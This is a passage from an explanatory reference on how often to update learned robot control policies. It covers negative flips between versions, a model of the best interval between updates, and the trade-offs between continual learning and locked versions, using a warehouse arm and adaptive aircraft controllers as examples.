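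Later work has mostly made adaptation narrower. A report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, still said that adaptive software had seen limited use in aviation. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller, planned for the Space Launch System rocket, that borrows concepts from the X-15's. The new controller multiplies an ordinary controller's gain by an adjustable factor to help in extreme conditions. *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*, by VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues, reports tests of it on a jet. In European civil aviation, the only published route to approval for learned networks still requires freezing their weights first.

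### Better on average, worse for the team

The X-15 pilots had to relearn how to land, and Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied a similar problem with software that advises people in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). In their online experiments, participants learned when to trust an AI's recommendation and when to overrule it. An update that made the AI more accurate could still make the team less successful, because people kept trusting the AI in cases where it had begun to make mistakes.

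The warehouse could have the same problem. Suppose version 12 fails on 50 of 1,000 orders, all with soft pouches. A packer checks the pouches and catches 90% of the failures, so five bad orders reach customers. Version 13 fails on 40 of 1,000 orders, ten with pouches and 30 with rigid boxes. The packer still checks only pouches and catches nine failures, so 31 bad orders reach customers, about six times as many as before, even though the arm fails 20% less often.

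Those 30 boxes are *negative flips*, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves earlier successes:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Here, compatibility is 920/950, or 96.8%. The group also penalized new errors during training, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan, Xiong and colleagues reduced negative flips in image classifiers by training the new model to agree with the old one, especially on images the old one had classified correctly.

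Negative flips are harder to count on a robot because chance affects each attempt. If version 12 has a 5% chance of failing on every pick, and it runs twice on the same goods, 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of picks will succeed the first time and fail the second, even though the policy is the same. The effect can be much larger, as it was for the robot agent whose results changed between identical runs. An operator should therefore compare success rates for each kind of goods, with enough trials of each, and tell the packers which kinds have become worse.

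Eliminating negative flips wouldn't by itself make an arm easy to work beside. If version 13 packs every box successfully but reaches each one from the other side, there are no negative flips, but the packer is still surprised. A warehouse has to measure changes in movement separately, for example by comparing the arm's path and timing on the same goods before and after an update.

### How often to update

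Waiting between updates gives people time to learn a version, but the world keeps changing while they do. A simple model can balance the two costs. Suppose each update causes c expected failures, and drift adds λ more failures per day for every day since the last update. After T days, the total from drift is λT²/2, so:

average extra failures per day = c/T + λT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest when the two are equal:

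best interval = √(2c/λ)

The earlier calculation for releasing a risky update to all 100 arms gave c = 20. If λ = 0.4, the best interval is √(40/0.4) = 10 days.

| Days between updates | Failures per day from updating | Failures per day from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 12 | 12.3 |

Updating twice as often or half as often as the ideal adds only 25% to the total. This tolerance helps because operators will seldom know λ precisely. For example, if the arms pack 48,000 orders a day and fail on 5% of them, the daily number of failures typically varies by about 50 through chance alone, which would hide such slow drift for months.

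Better release procedures shorten the best interval between updates. Trying the update on five arms first cuts the expected failures from an obvious regression to about 0.75 per update, and the best interval falls to two days. But if packers also spoil ten orders each time they get used to a new version, c rises from 0.75 to 10.75 and the best interval is about a week. Once the tests are good, the time people need to adjust may be the main reason not to update more often.

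The model also helps to explain why some people favour continuous learning. If a smaller update did proportionally less harm, c would shrink along with T, and the operator should update as often as possible. If every update does some fixed amount of harm, however small the change, it makes sense to wait. In the fleet experiments, sending out new weights more often lowered the success rate, which suggests that smaller updates aren't always proportionally safer.

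The model adds up failures as if they were all equally bad, which is reasonable for dropped pouches but not for catastrophic failures. If each update had a one in 10,000 chance of introducing a fault that kills someone, updating every ten days would give a 0.4% chance of a death per year, and updating daily would give 3.6%.

To include this in c, the operator has to decide how many failed orders equal a death. A million gives a best interval of 24 days, and ten million gives 71, but there is no real justification for choosing either number. The risk of one in 10,000 is just as uncertain, since it would take about 30,000 updates without a death to rule out a higher risk with 95% confidence. Waiting could also kill someone if the drift is in the brakes. The operator should therefore control lethal risks with fixed safety limits and regular inspection, and use the model only for failures that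 can be tolerated often enough to count.

### The case for continual updating

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They write about reinforcement learning, and their argument has three main premises:

1. The world is too complex for any policy the system can represent, and find with its resources, to be the best in every situation.
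2. The world keeps changing after release. The system's own actions change it, equipment ages, people's goals shift and new situations arise.
3. The system still receives a reward that reliably shows how well it is doing.

If all three hold, any policy the system settles on can still be improved, and the reward provides information for improving it, so the best learner never settles on one policy.

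The first two premises are convincing for most robots. As Behdin and colleagues note, even an industrial arm that repeats one task loses accuracy as its joints wear. The third premise is much weaker for machines that can hurt people. For example, a reward for completed orders does not account for a near miss with a packer's hand. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems with a trustworthy reward and warn that a degraded sensor could corrupt what the system learns.

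Also, the conclusion is about the best possible learner, which an operator may not have. The smallest robot fleets described earlier got worse as they kept learning, so a frozen policy would have done better.

Behdin and colleagues' real-world examples come from software. Cursor's code-completion system retrains on users' reactions in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours, and its updates arrive as discrete versions. One update reduced the number of suggestions by 21% while raising the acceptance rate by 28%. The ride-hailing company Lyft used a system that kept learning how to match drivers with passengers, and reported more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. A poor match delays somebody by a few minutes, so Lyft could let its system learn from mistakes, which would be unacceptable with a surgical robot.

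The group responds to the objection that fixed policies are safer by arguing that such policies either degrade unsafely or need people to intervene, and that both carry risks. This is a good argument against leaving version 12 in place for ten years. It doesn't show that a robot arm should change its own weights without a test, because people can also intervene by releasing version 13. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning, and object mainly to people deciding when it happens.

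The group recommends constant monitoring and fallback policies, which would help any operator. But it also recommends treating saved models as evolving rather than as separate versions. Separate versions are worth keeping for a warehouse arm, because without them the operator would find it very hard to tell which policy was running when someone was injured, or which one to restore.

### The case for locked versions

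The case for keeping weights fixed between releases has four premises:

1. Test results support only the version that engineers tested.
2. People and neighbouring machines need time to adjust to each version.
3. The locked version stays good enough until the next release.
4. Somebody will actually make the next release.

The first is the strongest, for the reasons given at the start of this reference. Evidence from the X-15 pilots and from Bansal and colleagues' experiments supports the second, although neither source measured how long people need to adjust to a new robot policy.

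Whether the third holds depends on how fast conditions change. A locked policy can probably cope with a gripper pad that wears out over months, but it won't cope with a gust of wind unless it can already adjust to wind without a change to its weights.

The fourth is the most likely to fail in practice. Testing costs money, and a company may keep postponing it, as the factory did when it left a proven improvement unused after one bad change to its control code. Without a planned successor, a locked version stays in use as it becomes outdated. Operators who choose locked versions should therefore set a date for reviewing each one and a failure rate that triggers an earlier review.

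On balance, locked versions are better for machines that can injure people, provided the operator replaces each version regularly. Continual updating is easier to justify where mistakes do little damage, the reward captures nearly everything that matters, and nobody nearby has to anticipate the machine's movements.

### Four compromises

An operator can let only some parts of the system learn, as in the 16-robot fleet. Engineers then have less to check, but only if the parts are reasonably independent. On the F-15, a weight in the pitch network changed how the aircraft rolled, so testing the pitch response alone would have missed the fault. Similarly, the warehouse would have to test the whole arm even if only its grip had changed.

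Fixed bounds are easier to check, especially for one or two settings, but they also limit the benefit of adaptation. One of the F-15's pitch weights reached its limit during formation flights, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes think a higher limit might have allowed better tracking. The X-15 had the opposite problem, a range that was too wide for some conditions. Bounds should therefore depend on the situation, as they do in gain scheduling, with a narrower range when the machine moves fast or works near people. It also makes sense to limit how quickly a setting can change, as the F-15's monitor did with the networks' commands.

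Updating between shifts has very little downside and helps people most, because the arm behaves consistently while somebody is working beside it and a supervisor can show the next shift what has changed before the arm starts. This timing doesn't make the new version safer, and a nightly update would still give packers something new to learn every morning. With the figures above, the warehouse could install an update every second Monday and lose little compared with the ideal interval of ten days.

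The fourth compromise is for the policy to estimate current conditions without changing its weights, as the drone did with the wind. Engineers can test the frozen policy across many simulated winds, and every drone with the same weights will respond alike to the same recent measurements. People may still find the policy's behavior hard to anticipate because they can't see its estimates. A warehouse arm that mistakes a light box for a heavy one might lift it much too fast. A simple display of the box's estimated weight would give the packer some warning.

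Inference also works best for conditions that training covered. It could help version 12 lift an unusually heavy box, but probably wouldn't teach that version to grip a pouch unlike anything in its training.
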